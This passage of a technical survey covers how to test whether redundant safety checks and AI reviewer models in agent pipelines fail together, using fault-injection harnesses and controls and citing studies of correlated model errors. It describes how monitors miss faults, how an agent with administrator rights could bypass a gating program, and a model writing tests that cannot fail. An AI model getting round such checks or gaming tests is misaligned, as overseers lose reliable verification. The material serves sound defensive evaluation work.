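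If the program finds k proofs that share no sources and at most k − 1 sources are faulty, the conclusion must have been true when the readings were taken. Otherwise every proof would contain at least one false reading, and those readings would come from k different faulty sources. The program also requires the action to be safe in every fault scenario that the evidence has not ruled out. Some actions need another check at the moment of execution. In one test case, the reason for an action disappeared before execution. The action went ahead when the caller could skip this check, but not when a trusted registry required it.

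He and Yu tested the design with live models on 31 cases that met its assumptions. The program approved no unsafe action in 465 runs. They also wrote five cases that broke an assumption, for example with a wrong rule or a source assigned to the wrong group. The program approved the unsafe action in all five when simple software replaced the language models, and in 47 of 75 runs with live models.

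The wrong-rule cases from He and Yu are the closest published measurement to Czerwinski's rule test. Two proofs can use separate evidence and still apply the same rule, but the program counts only shared evidence as a common source. In one such case, the program approved the unsafe action in 0 of 20 runs because Claude Sonnet never submitted all the proofs needed for it. When He and Yu added a helper that automatically drew every conclusion the rules allowed, the program approved the unsafe action in 20 of 20 runs. The helper also raised the number of useful actions in the other cases from 60 to 80 out of 80. In a separate run with several models, the Claude agents again left out the wrong rule, while the GPT agents and Qwen3-8B applied it and the program approved the action. He and Yu say the Claude agents' hesitation was luck specific to the model and that the architecture does not guarantee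 it.

The design therefore reduces dependence on shared evidence but leaves the rules as a single point of failure. He and Yu wrote and labelled all the test cases themselves. In their trials on a real database cluster, the cluster's own software already prevented two main servers from running at once, and they acknowledge that a conventional program would have made the same promotion decision after a clear crash. When they tested write access on the same cluster, the database refused a direct change from an ordinary agent account but allowed one from an administrator account, so an agent with administrator rights could bypass the program.

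## Building a harness whose faults take effect and whose alarms work

When a planted fault raises no alarm, the checks may be coupled, the fault may have had no effect, or the alarm may not work. The test harness, which is the software that plants the fault, runs the checks and scores their reactions, has to tell these cases apart. It is separate from a coding agent's own harness, which carries out the model's tool calls. Most published tools measure whether an agent finishes its task despite a fault, while the four-run design below measures whether two checks fail together. The design is a proposal with no published results, but experiments on agents and on ordinary software support its individual parts.

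### The parts of a harness

A harness needs an injector, an isolated copy of the pipeline's state, a trace, a scorer and a rollback. In the replica example, the injector changes the query count from three to zero. The isolated copy holds the database, the monitoring feed, the rule files and every agent's memory, so an approved deletion does no harm. The trace records what each check read, where that information came from and what verdict the check gave. The scorer compares the verdicts with the right answer, which the tester knows in advance. The rollback restores the copy before the next run.

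The fault injector should stay in place during clean runs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied faults in the messages that agents send each other. All runs used the same interceptor, but in the clean runs it passed each message on unchanged. If only the faulty runs had used the interceptor, a difference between the runs could have come from the interceptor itself, for instance because it delayed or reformatted messages.

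The harness has to log which values it changed and keep that information from the checks. As a safety measure, the injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds a header to every altered tool response to mark it as a fault. A reviewer model that could read such a header might reject a proposal because of it, and the tester would wrongly record a detection. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the labels in a separate record and removing them from the traces before diagnosis.

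Incomplete rollback between test runs can make an agent's parts appear to depend on each other. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, tested an agent that takes food and drink orders. At first they reused one running copy of the agent for several passes through their tests. An order from one pass was still there in the next, so tests that listed the current orders failed no matter which part of the agent they had broken. This made it look as if every part depended on the order list. They noticed the mistake only when they ran the tests twice with no fault and got different results. They then built a fresh copy for each pass.

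### Four runs

Suppose two checks count the queries the replica is serving. Check A reads the count from the monitoring feed, check B reads it from the activity log, and a comparison raises an alarm if the two counts differ. The tester suspects the feed and the log both get their figures from one collector, a program that gathers measurements from the server. The true count is three, and the planted fault changes it to zero.

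```
for fault in [none, path A only, path B only, collector]:
    restore the snapshot
    plant the fault
    count_A = check A looks up the query count
    count_B = check B looks up the query count
    alarm   = (count_A != count_B), as the pipeline reports it
    save both counts, the alarm and the trace
restore the snapshot
```

| Fault | Alarm if only one path uses the collector | Alarm if both paths use it |
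|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Path A only | Yes | Yes |
| Path B only | Yes | Yes |
| Collector | Yes | No |

Only the collector run distinguishes independent paths from coupled ones, and the other runs are controls needed to interpret its result. The run without a fault is the negative control. If it raises an alarm, the comparison is faulty or something has leaked from an earlier run. The two single-path runs are positive controls, because the tester knows that the counts differ. If either raises no alarm, the comparison cannot detect a difference, so the lack of an alarm in the collector run does not show whether the paths are coupled.

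The tester also needs the counts, because the alarm alone doesn't show whether the paths are coupled. If the alarm stays silent in the collector run and both counts are zero, the paths are coupled. If both counts are still three, either neither path uses the collector or the fault never took effect, and the collector's own output shows which. The alarm can also sound when the paths are coupled, if the fault makes both counts wrong in different ways, for example because one path averages the false zero with earlier readings.

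When the checks are reviewers that approve or reject proposals, the test case should be a bad proposal, and a rejection is the alarm. With no fault planted, both reviewers should reject it, so that run is a positive control. The negative control has to be a sound proposal that both should approve. A language model's verdicts can vary, so the tester has to repeat every run, and how many times depends on the claim the tester wants to make.

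### Where existing tools plant faults

Existing tools differ mainly in where the fault enters. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) changes the response of one tool. *ChaosLLM* (2026) describes another injector that sits between an agent and its tools. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* changes the model's responses as they travel over the network, so the agent's code doesn't have to change. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, which is built on a common standard for tracing software and can inject faults into messages, tool calls and model calls.

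| Tool or study | Where the fault enters | What the published tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck | Tool responses | Whether the agent handles the fault correctly |
| *ChaosLLM* | Tool responses | Task success, invented answers and timeouts |
| AgentChaos | Model responses | Task success |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues' llmmas-otel | Messages, tool calls and model calls | Extra running time |
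| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | Task success and effects on later agents |

AgentCheck's controls are the closest to those of the four-run design. It first runs the agent normally and saves each tool response with the tool's name, its arguments and the position of the call. It then runs the agent again, replaying the saved responses with exactly one changed. A developer can then add a safeguard and run the agent a third time with the same fault. If the agent makes a call that was not in the original run, AgentCheck sends it to the live tool, so a tester still needs an isolated copy of anything that tool can change.

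Several of these studies suggest planting plausible wrong values rather than crashes. In AgentCheck's tests, DeepSeek correctly handled 39 of 40 tool failures, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only 29 of 40 cases with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Llama, the weakest agent tested, handled 26 of the tool failures and 13 of the data cases. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data cases themselves, so the gap may partly reflect how hard they made them. But *ChaosLLM* reports the same pattern in preliminary experiments, and Zhou and colleagues report it for messages between agents. At the step where one agent passes evidence to the next, no failure was silent when a required message never arrived, but 76.2% of failures gave no immediate sign when the message arrived with part of its content missing. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required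 pieces of evidence.

The results from llmmas-otel show why a tester also needs repeated runs without a fault. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The whole task took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds. They attribute the slowdown to effects that spread through later steps. Ordinary variation could account for some of it, since the same task can run differently each time. A mean so far above the median also suggests that a few long runs raised the average.

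### Measuring joint failure instead of task success

A task can succeed even though a check has failed, so a score based only on the final result can miss the failure. Zhou and colleagues compared two workflows. In the first, evidence passed from a worker through a verifier to the final decision. The second also sent the evidence straight to the decision. In one part of the study, the second workflow completed every task despite the planted faults, but in 97.2% of those runs at least one agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

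In their main experiment, the extra route raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when the evidence message disappeared after the routes had split. When the fault occurred before the split, the gain was less than 0.7 points, because both routes carried the same damage. In a smaller set of 18 runs where the fault reached every route, none succeeded. The single-path and collector runs show the same contrast in the checks' verdicts rather than in task success.

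A tool that alters replies can easily produce the two single-path runs, but the collector run needs a fault in the source itself. If the tester puts the same false count into both replies, both checks receive it whether or not they share a source, so the run can't show whether they are coupled. The fault also has to last long enough for both checks to read it. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* can make faults permanent, transient or intermittent. If a transient fault disappears after one call, the first check reads the false value and the second reads the true one, so two coupled checks would look independent.

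Many pipelines stop as soon as one check flags a fault, which saves time but leaves the next check's verdict unknown. For a coupling test, every check has to finish and the scorer has to record each verdict separately. The scorer can then count how often checks A and B both miss the fault, only A misses it, only B misses it, or neither does.

For reviewers who sometimes err, the single-path runs also predict what the shared run should look like. Suppose reviewer A approves a bad proposal 90% of the time when its evidence is false, reviewer B does so 80% of the time, and each does so 5% of the time when its evidence is true. Suppose also that they err independently once their evidence is fixed. If the planted fault reaches only A, both should approve in

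0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of runs.

If it reaches both, they should both approve in

0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of runs.

A result near 72% therefore suggests that the source is shared. A result close to 80%, the highest B's own error rate allows, would suggest that something else also makes the two reviewers err in the same runs.

Averaging over many tests can hide a complete failure of one part. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their food-ordering agent, using 238 tests in 23 groups. Most groups covered a single part of the agent, and none of the tests called a language model. They disabled one part at a time and reran all the tests. The table gives five of the seven results, in percentage points.

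| Part disabled | Fall in overall pass rate | Fall in that part's own pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting requests outside the agent's job | 1.7 | 36 |
| Escalating difficult cases | 4.6 | 50 |
| Scanning for attacks | 5.0 | 63 |
| Splitting a request into steps | 5.9 | 91 |
| Matching words to catalogue entries | 26.5 | 95 |

The part in the first row had only 11 of the 238 tests. Four of them failed, which is 36% of its own tests but 1.7% of the total. Even if all 11 had failed, the overall rate would have fallen by less than 5 points. The last row is different because many other parts use the catalogue entries.

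Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disabling a part is almost bound to make its own tests fail, since those tests check that part. The results for the other groups of tests mostly stayed the same, which is more informative because it means the failures pointed to the right part. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with a Starbucks menu. They chose all seven faults themselves, so it is uncertain how well the method would locate faults that arise naturally.

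Their harness also leaves the score blank for any group that has no tests, instead of giving it 100%. Four of the 23 groups were blank, including the one for memory. A coupling test should likewise leave a check unscored if no planted fault has ever reached it, instead of counting its lack of failures in its favour.

### Proof that the fault took effect

A planted fault may have no visible effect for several reasons. The program may never run the altered part or read the altered value, it may read the value and still compute the same result, or it may compute a different result that no check can detect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) counted some of these cases separately in OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. Of the 37 faults that one injection tool planted in a set of functions, 34 took effect, but only 19 runs ended in an observable failure. A tester who assumed that every planted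 fault was active and harmful would have overestimated how many failures the platform's checks had missed.

Faults may also fail to reach their target because the run ends too early. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults, and in 318 of them the workflow stopped before the fault could reach the chosen message. They excluded those runs when calculating the faults' effects. A coupling test should do the same but report how many runs it excluded, because if the faults in a large share of runs never take effect, the test covers much less than was scheduled.

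Confirming that a fault took effect doesn't explain why a check missed it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in simulated shop and airline systems and confirmed that 1,189 of 1,191 took effect. In one test, an agent tried to change a flight booking, and the system reported success but left the booking unchanged. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, it relied on the false report. It had seen the unchanged booking before relying on the report in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never looked in the other 57.

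DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the booking in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. GPT-5.6-Luna reread the booking before using the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. The main difference between the models was therefore whether they reread the booking, which an overall failure rate would not have shown.

The same distinction applies to redundant checks. Suppose both reviewers approve the deletion of a busy replica. If the trace shows that one of them could have read the database engine's status but didn't, the team should require that reading. If the reviewer read the status and approved anyway, requiring another reading is unlikely to help. The contrary evidence also has to come from a source that the fault did not alter, a condition that He and colleagues include in their definition.

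Small changes to the test environment can affect whether an agent checks a report. When He and colleagues removed a cue that had led agents to reread the booking, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. They relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. An isolated copy of the pipeline therefore needs the same prompts and tool messages as the original. Otherwise, the test may find failures that the real pipeline would avoid, or miss failures that it would have.

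For each run, the harness should save the altered value at its source, the value each check received and the result each check computed from it. In the replica example, the record would show that the collector reported zero, that the rule check received zero and that its test for active queries changed from "fail" to "pass". If the fault's effect is missing at one of these points, the tester knows where the fault stopped.

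### A validated test suite that missed half the faults

Teams often validate a set of checks by running it on one version of a program they believe is correct and another they believe is broken. If the checks pass the correct version and fail the broken one, the team accepts them. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, measured how well this validation works.

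They studied software that rebuilds a conversation with an agent from events that may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. They wrote a correct version, a version with six kinds of defect and a suite of 11 checks. The suite worked by the usual standard, because the correct version passed all 11 checks and the defective version failed eight. One other check could not run on the defective version.

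Xu and Tao then made versions with a single fault each. In one, they removed the code that recognises a repeated event by its identifier. All 11 checks still passed, including two described as tests for repeated events. The program also had a sequence guard, which ignored any event whose sequence number was not higher than the last one. Every repeated event in the tests had a sequence number, so the guard blocked it. Even without the guard, the repeated events would have changed nothing, because they would have written the same message to the same place. To expose the fault, Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, in which a repeated event had no sequence number and appended text to a message.

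Redundant checks in a pipeline hide each other's failures. Suppose somebody removes the clause about active queries from the rule check. The log comparison still blocks the deletion of a busy replica, so a test that checks only whether the replica survives will pass. The tester has to look at the rule check's verdict, or create a case that only the rule check can stop, for example by also giving the log comparison a false log. Xu and Tao point to an established testing criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires cases where one condition alone decides the outcome.

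For the main measurement, Xu and Tao froze the 12 checks and recorded a fingerprint of the suite. An outside reader then specified ten new faults. The reader knew how the system worked and what the checks were called, but had not designed or seen the test inputs. Xu and Tao ran the suite once, and it caught five of the ten faults.

They compared each faulty version with the correct one step by step to find out why the other five had gone undetected. Three had never taken effect. One of these made the program ignore capital letters when it compared session names, but no test used two names that differed only in capitals, so the faulty code always gave the right answer. Testing a changed refund limit with a $50 request would have the same problem if the old and new limits treated that request the same way. Even the strictest check could not have caught these three faults with the existing inputs.

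The other two faults did change the program's internal state, but the checks could not detect the change. In one, the program stored only the latest event identifier instead of all of them. Its memory soon differed from the correct version's, but no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived, so the visible conversation stayed correct. A tester could expose such a fault by using a new input or by letting the checks inspect the program's memory.

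Xu and Tao next listed seven ways inputs could differ and found that their tests covered only two. Before writing new tests, they recorded which of the five missed faults each gap should explain. They then added one input for each gap and reused the existing pass conditions. All five faults now failed the checks that Xu and Tao had predicted. This is good evidence that the inputs were the problem, but it does not show that the larger suite would catch ten out of ten new faults, because they designed the inputs after studying these five.

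The original score of five out of ten is not a natural detection rate either, since the outside reader was trying to find weaknesses. The software was small and artificial and contained no language model. But the result shows that a suite can pass the usual validation and still have serious gaps, and that a lack of alarms can mean either a sound system or a weak suite.

### Refusals that no test covers

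Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested a checker directly by removing its ability to reject packages of evidence about AI agents. The checker, which Hill wrote, recomputes the results stated in a package and rejects the package if they don't match. Its code contained 112 refusal statements, each adding a reason for rejecting a package.

Hill deleted one refusal statement at a time and ran all the existing tests, which included 114 test cases, a valid package that the checker should accept and 16 altered packages that it should refuse. For 75 of the 112 statements, all the tests still passed, so none of them depended on that refusal. Some of the 75 may have been impossible to trigger, but Hill later found inputs that triggered nearly all the refusals in a newer version, so most of the 75 could probably be triggered and were untested.

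The 16 altered packages were meant to prove that the checker could refuse, but on their own they revealed only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could have revealed at most 16, because each package can reveal only one. A package that triggers exactly one refusal gets through only if that refusal is deleted, and a package that triggers several is still refused after any single deletion. A test set with one planted fault for each problem the team has imagined therefore covers a smaller share of the checker's refusals as the checker grows.

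Hill repaired four known defects and added an altered package for each, but the tests still covered only 37 of the original 112 refusal statements. The repairs also added seven new refusal statements, of which the tests covered two. Hill then added 75 tests, each for a refusal that the existing tests had missed, and coverage rose to 112 of 119. As Hill acknowledges, most of that rise was inevitable because the new tests targeted the statements that the score counted. Even a perfect score would not show whether the checker needs refusals that nobody has written.

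During this work, Hill's own instruments reported success seven times while measuring nothing. One script reported that the checker had refused all 16 altered packages, but the checker had never started, and the script had counted the startup error as a refusal. Months later, a wrong path caused the same false result, which was noticeable because the valid package was also reported as refused. Another time, the tests appeared to catch all 119 deletions, but two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything, so every run failed and the script counted each one as a catch. The script now stops unless all the tests pass on the unaltered checker.

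Four of the seven failures occurred in tools that Hill had written to find this kind of error. All the measurements come from one person's tests of their own software, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanisms are common enough to matter for any harness. For example, a script that counts any response other than "approve" as a detection will record an offline reviewer model as catching every fault.

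An alarm can also go off for the wrong reason. On some Windows computers, the software that downloads Hill's files changes their line endings, so their fingerprints no longer match. The checker still rejected all 20 altered packages in the newer test set, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the intended reason. A script that tested only for rejection would have reported success. The negative control revealed the problem, because the checker rejected the valid package too. The scorer should therefore compare the stated reason with the planted fault, as well as recording the rejection.

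### A new test must fail on the old code

Maher's *Trust the harness, not the model* gives a simple rule for finding tests that cannot fail. Maher uses a language model to write code and a series of automatic checks to decide whether to accept it. Two bugs got through although all the tests passed. In one, the model had added an error counter that the working program never increased. The test increased the counter itself and then confirmed that it had gone up.

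Maher's remedy was to also run every new test on the code from before the change. If the test passes on both versions, it does not test the change, and the system rejects it. The model wrote the first version of this safeguard, and four of its six tests still passed with the safeguard removed. A review that applied the same rule caught the problem before the code was used. This is one developer's account and does not measure how often models write such tests.

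The rule also applies when a team adds a check to a pipeline. The tester plants a fault and runs the pipeline without the new check, and the fault should get through. With the check added, the same fault should raise an alarm. If the old pipeline already caught the fault, that case cannot show that the new check adds anything. The old version must also fail for the right reason. A test that calls a function the old code lacks will crash whatever it tests, and counting that crash as a failure repeats the mistake in Hill's script, which counted a startup error as a refusal.

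### Deciding which runs count

A harness can apply these lessons automatically before it reports any coupling between the two lookups:

1. If the run without a fault raises an alarm, reject the whole batch.
2. If either single-path run raises no alarm, reject the batch as well.
3. If the trace of the collector run does not show the false count leaving the collector, mark that run as not activated.
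4. If both checks used the false count, record a joint failure, even if the comparison raised an alarm for some other reason.

The controls have to run in the same batch as the test, on the same computers and with the same settings, because a wrong path or a changed prompt may have disabled the alarm since an earlier positive control passed. Occasional false alarms and missed faults are normal with language models, so the tester should set the acceptable number for each control before the batch starts.

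Somebody who did not build the checks should write at least some of the faults. The builder tends to plant problems that the checks already anticipate, and a perfect score on those is little evidence that the checks will catch others. Xu and Tao's procedure, with frozen checks and an outsider who has not seen the test cases, is a practical model. The team should report every result, including any faults that never took effect.

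After that, the team can use the missed faults to improve the checks, then keep those faults as regression tests, which show whether an old problem has returned. But the faults can no longer be used to measure how well the checks handle unfamiliar ones. The team needs a new set for that, preferably from someone who has not seen the old one.

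## Checks that share a model

Two reviewers can reach the same wrong conclusion because they run on the same model or on similar ones, even if they have separate evidence, the correct rule and a sound anchor record. A tester can check for this by planting errors in the work under review, giving every reviewer the same work and the same accurate evidence, and comparing which errors each one misses. The errors go in the work because it is hard to plant a fault in a model's weights.

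Suppose a tester plants 100 errors, and reviewers A and B, two sessions of one model, miss 40 each. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 40 × 40 / 100 = 16 in common. Suppose they have 32 in common. The extra 16 may come from the shared model, or only from some errors being hard for any reviewer. To separate these causes, the tester adds reviewer C, which runs on a different model and also misses 40. If A and C have 22 misses in common, hard errors would account for about six of the extra 16 that A and B have in common, and the shared model for the other ten.

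This comparison isolates the effect of sharing a model only if C is about as skilled as B. Most published experiments compare models of different skill, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

### Separately written programs

Engineers first measured this kind of coupling in human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

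Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the programs'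 limited precision.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than common ones. They do not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They caution that they studied only one application, and they say voting may still be worthwhile.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

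Using different programming languages did not remove the overlap. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two launch conditions depend on whether a circle of a given radius can contain three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that encloses them, for instance when the points lie almost in a line.

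Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the circle mistake and failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups would contain at least two of these programs and fail on all 419 inputs, giving an average of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures per group, close to the published 130.99. Voting therefore removed nearly all the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

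In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two. Changing the language made little difference, and changing the prompt made almost none.

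Nogueira and colleagues also compared pairs of programs, calculating the expected overlap as in the example of the 100 planted errors. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did. A team that tests its reviewers only on typical cases may therefore underestimate how strongly the reviewers' failures are correlated.

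Yet the single-model groups solved slightly more problems than the mixed groups, 92% against 90%. Strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, because more of their programs passed the initial screening. The mixed groups gained more from voting but started from weaker programs.

### Two agents on one model

Programs written by agents only indirectly show how agents behave in a pipeline. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied pipelines directly in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and deliberately varied the model, as part of a larger project on certifying the reliability of agent systems. In each of 18,000 missions, agent A did a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and handed its output to agent B. Ordinary code scored both agents, so no model's judgement could make their failures look alike.

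Agent A always ran on Mistral Small 24B. Agent B ran on the same model, on Ministral 8B from the same company, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds that B fails when A fails, divided by the odds that B fails when A succeeds. It equals 1 if the failures are independent.

| Agent B's model | A fails | B fails | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
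|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

With one model in both roles, the two agents failed together in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Changing B's model weakened the association significantly. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would.

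The odds ratio adjusts for differences in how often the models fail, and by that measure the gap between the same vendor and a different one is small enough to be due to chance. The share of joint failures is higher with a different vendor, but this is misleading because the share doesn't adjust for those differences. Ministral, a weaker model, failed alone in 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, and these extra solo failures lower its share.

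The experiment included only one substitute from each vendor, so it does not show that the vendor never matters. The vendor is also only a rough guide to how similar two models are. Ghanem lists training data, a teacher model that both learned from, and similar safety training as things models can share, and two models from one company may differ in most of these.

The 90.0% figure probably overstates the effect of the shared model, because A's bad output can make B fail. In a smaller run, A ran on Grok 4.5 and failed in under 2% of missions. B still ran on Mistral Small, but its failure rate was 5.9% instead of 37.2%.

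In a secondary experiment that avoids this problem, three workers received the same mission separately and never saw each other's output. Two workers on the same model both failed in 82.5% of the missions where either failed. When one of them switched to Ministral or Gemma, the share dropped to between 61% and 64%. The other two workers stayed on Mistral Small, and their overlap remained at 83% to 85% whichever model the third worker used, so a change in the tasks or the servers is unlikely to have caused the drop.

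Even the pairs from different vendors were far from independent. Some kinds of mission were probably hard for any small model, since the missions came from only six generators. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes also differed from Mistral Small in skill. In addition, no agent had the job of finding another's errors.

### Which errors a second reviewer adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of writing and code in Korean, 150 errors in total. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all the pieces, which were ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Reviewers examined them in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

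Song distinguishes four dimensions of independence between an author and a reviewer:

- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- **Temporal:** the reviewer examines the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- **Structural:** the reviewer is not subordinate to the author.
- **Model:** the reviewer runs on a different model.

The main comparison varies the model used for review. A pair of reviews counts as finding an error if either review reports it. All these reviewers worked in fresh sessions and saw only the work, not the original request.

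| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews. Its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10, so the experiment does not show whether mixing models is better than using the strongest outside model twice.

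The first Claude review found 56 errors and missed 94. A second Claude review found 8 of those 94, while GPT-5.4 found 29. Part of this difference is due to skill or luck, because GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, while the three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29. Together, the first Claude review and GPT-5.4 missed 65 errors. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 54.

The tutorial results are better evidence of a weakness specific to Claude. Song scored each reviewer with F1, a measure that rewards finding the planted errors and penalises reports that match none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored lower overall than Claude in a fresh session. On the tutorials, however, every condition with an outside model, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher than every condition with Claude. Greater overall skill cannot explain that result, but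 the scoring method might. It matched words in the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English.

The other dimensions had less clear effects. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, not a significant difference. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. A second round of review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh-session score.

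Song excluded one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not check the remaining Claude records against raw output. A more important limitation here is that Claude itself planted the errors, and a model has to recognise an error to plant it deliberately. The planted errors therefore probably include few of the mistakes that Claude cannot detect, which are the ones that would make two Claude reviewers fail together.

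*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small software services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. A separate verifier, either Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session or GPT-5.5, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. To compare the tests, Sion and April planted 46 faults, each a small code change, in correct versions of the services. They repeated the experiment five times.

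| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The fresh Claude session detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one fault less often. It detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did and none less often. Sion and April later found that their harness had run some valid tests incorrectly and counted them as failures. Rescoring those tests did not change the ranking.

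This result is good evidence for using a separate session but weak evidence about shared blind spots, because the builder made no mistakes that a second Claude session could have overlooked. All its programs passed the hidden tests, but its own tests were incomplete. In one service, for example, each payment carries a key that prevents a retry from charging the customer twice, and that key must belong to the user, not the login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests missed the two planted faults of this kind all ten times. The separate session caught them six times.

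GPT-5.5 may also have searched less thoroughly. Its runs used about 70,000 tokens per service after the initial build, compared with 126,000 for runs with the fresh Claude session. Sion and April acknowledge that with only one model from each provider, they cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability. One fault in the equipment-loan service escaped every set of tests in every run, including those with GPT-5.5.

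### Separating skill, context and blind spots

An experiment that swaps the roles of two models helps reconcile these results. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex each write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code, and submitted a final version.

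| Writer | Failed drafts | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by Codex | Working drafts Claude broke | Working drafts Codex broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | 33 | 26 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%. Codex's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%, a drop that is only just statistically significant. The reviewer's skill and the quality of the draft can explain why one review helped and the other hurt. The difference between the models cannot, because both pairings contain the same two models. Reviewer skill and draft quality could also explain why GPT-5.4 helped in Song's experiment and GPT-5.5 did not help in Sion and April's.

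Crossing two writers with two reviewers also makes it possible to estimate a blind spot separately from skill. Let m(r, w) be the share of writer w's failed drafts that reviewer r does not fix. Suppose this share is the sum of three things: how weak the reviewer is, how hard the writer's errors are, and a penalty b that applies only when reviewer and writer are the same model. Then

b = [m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)] / 2.

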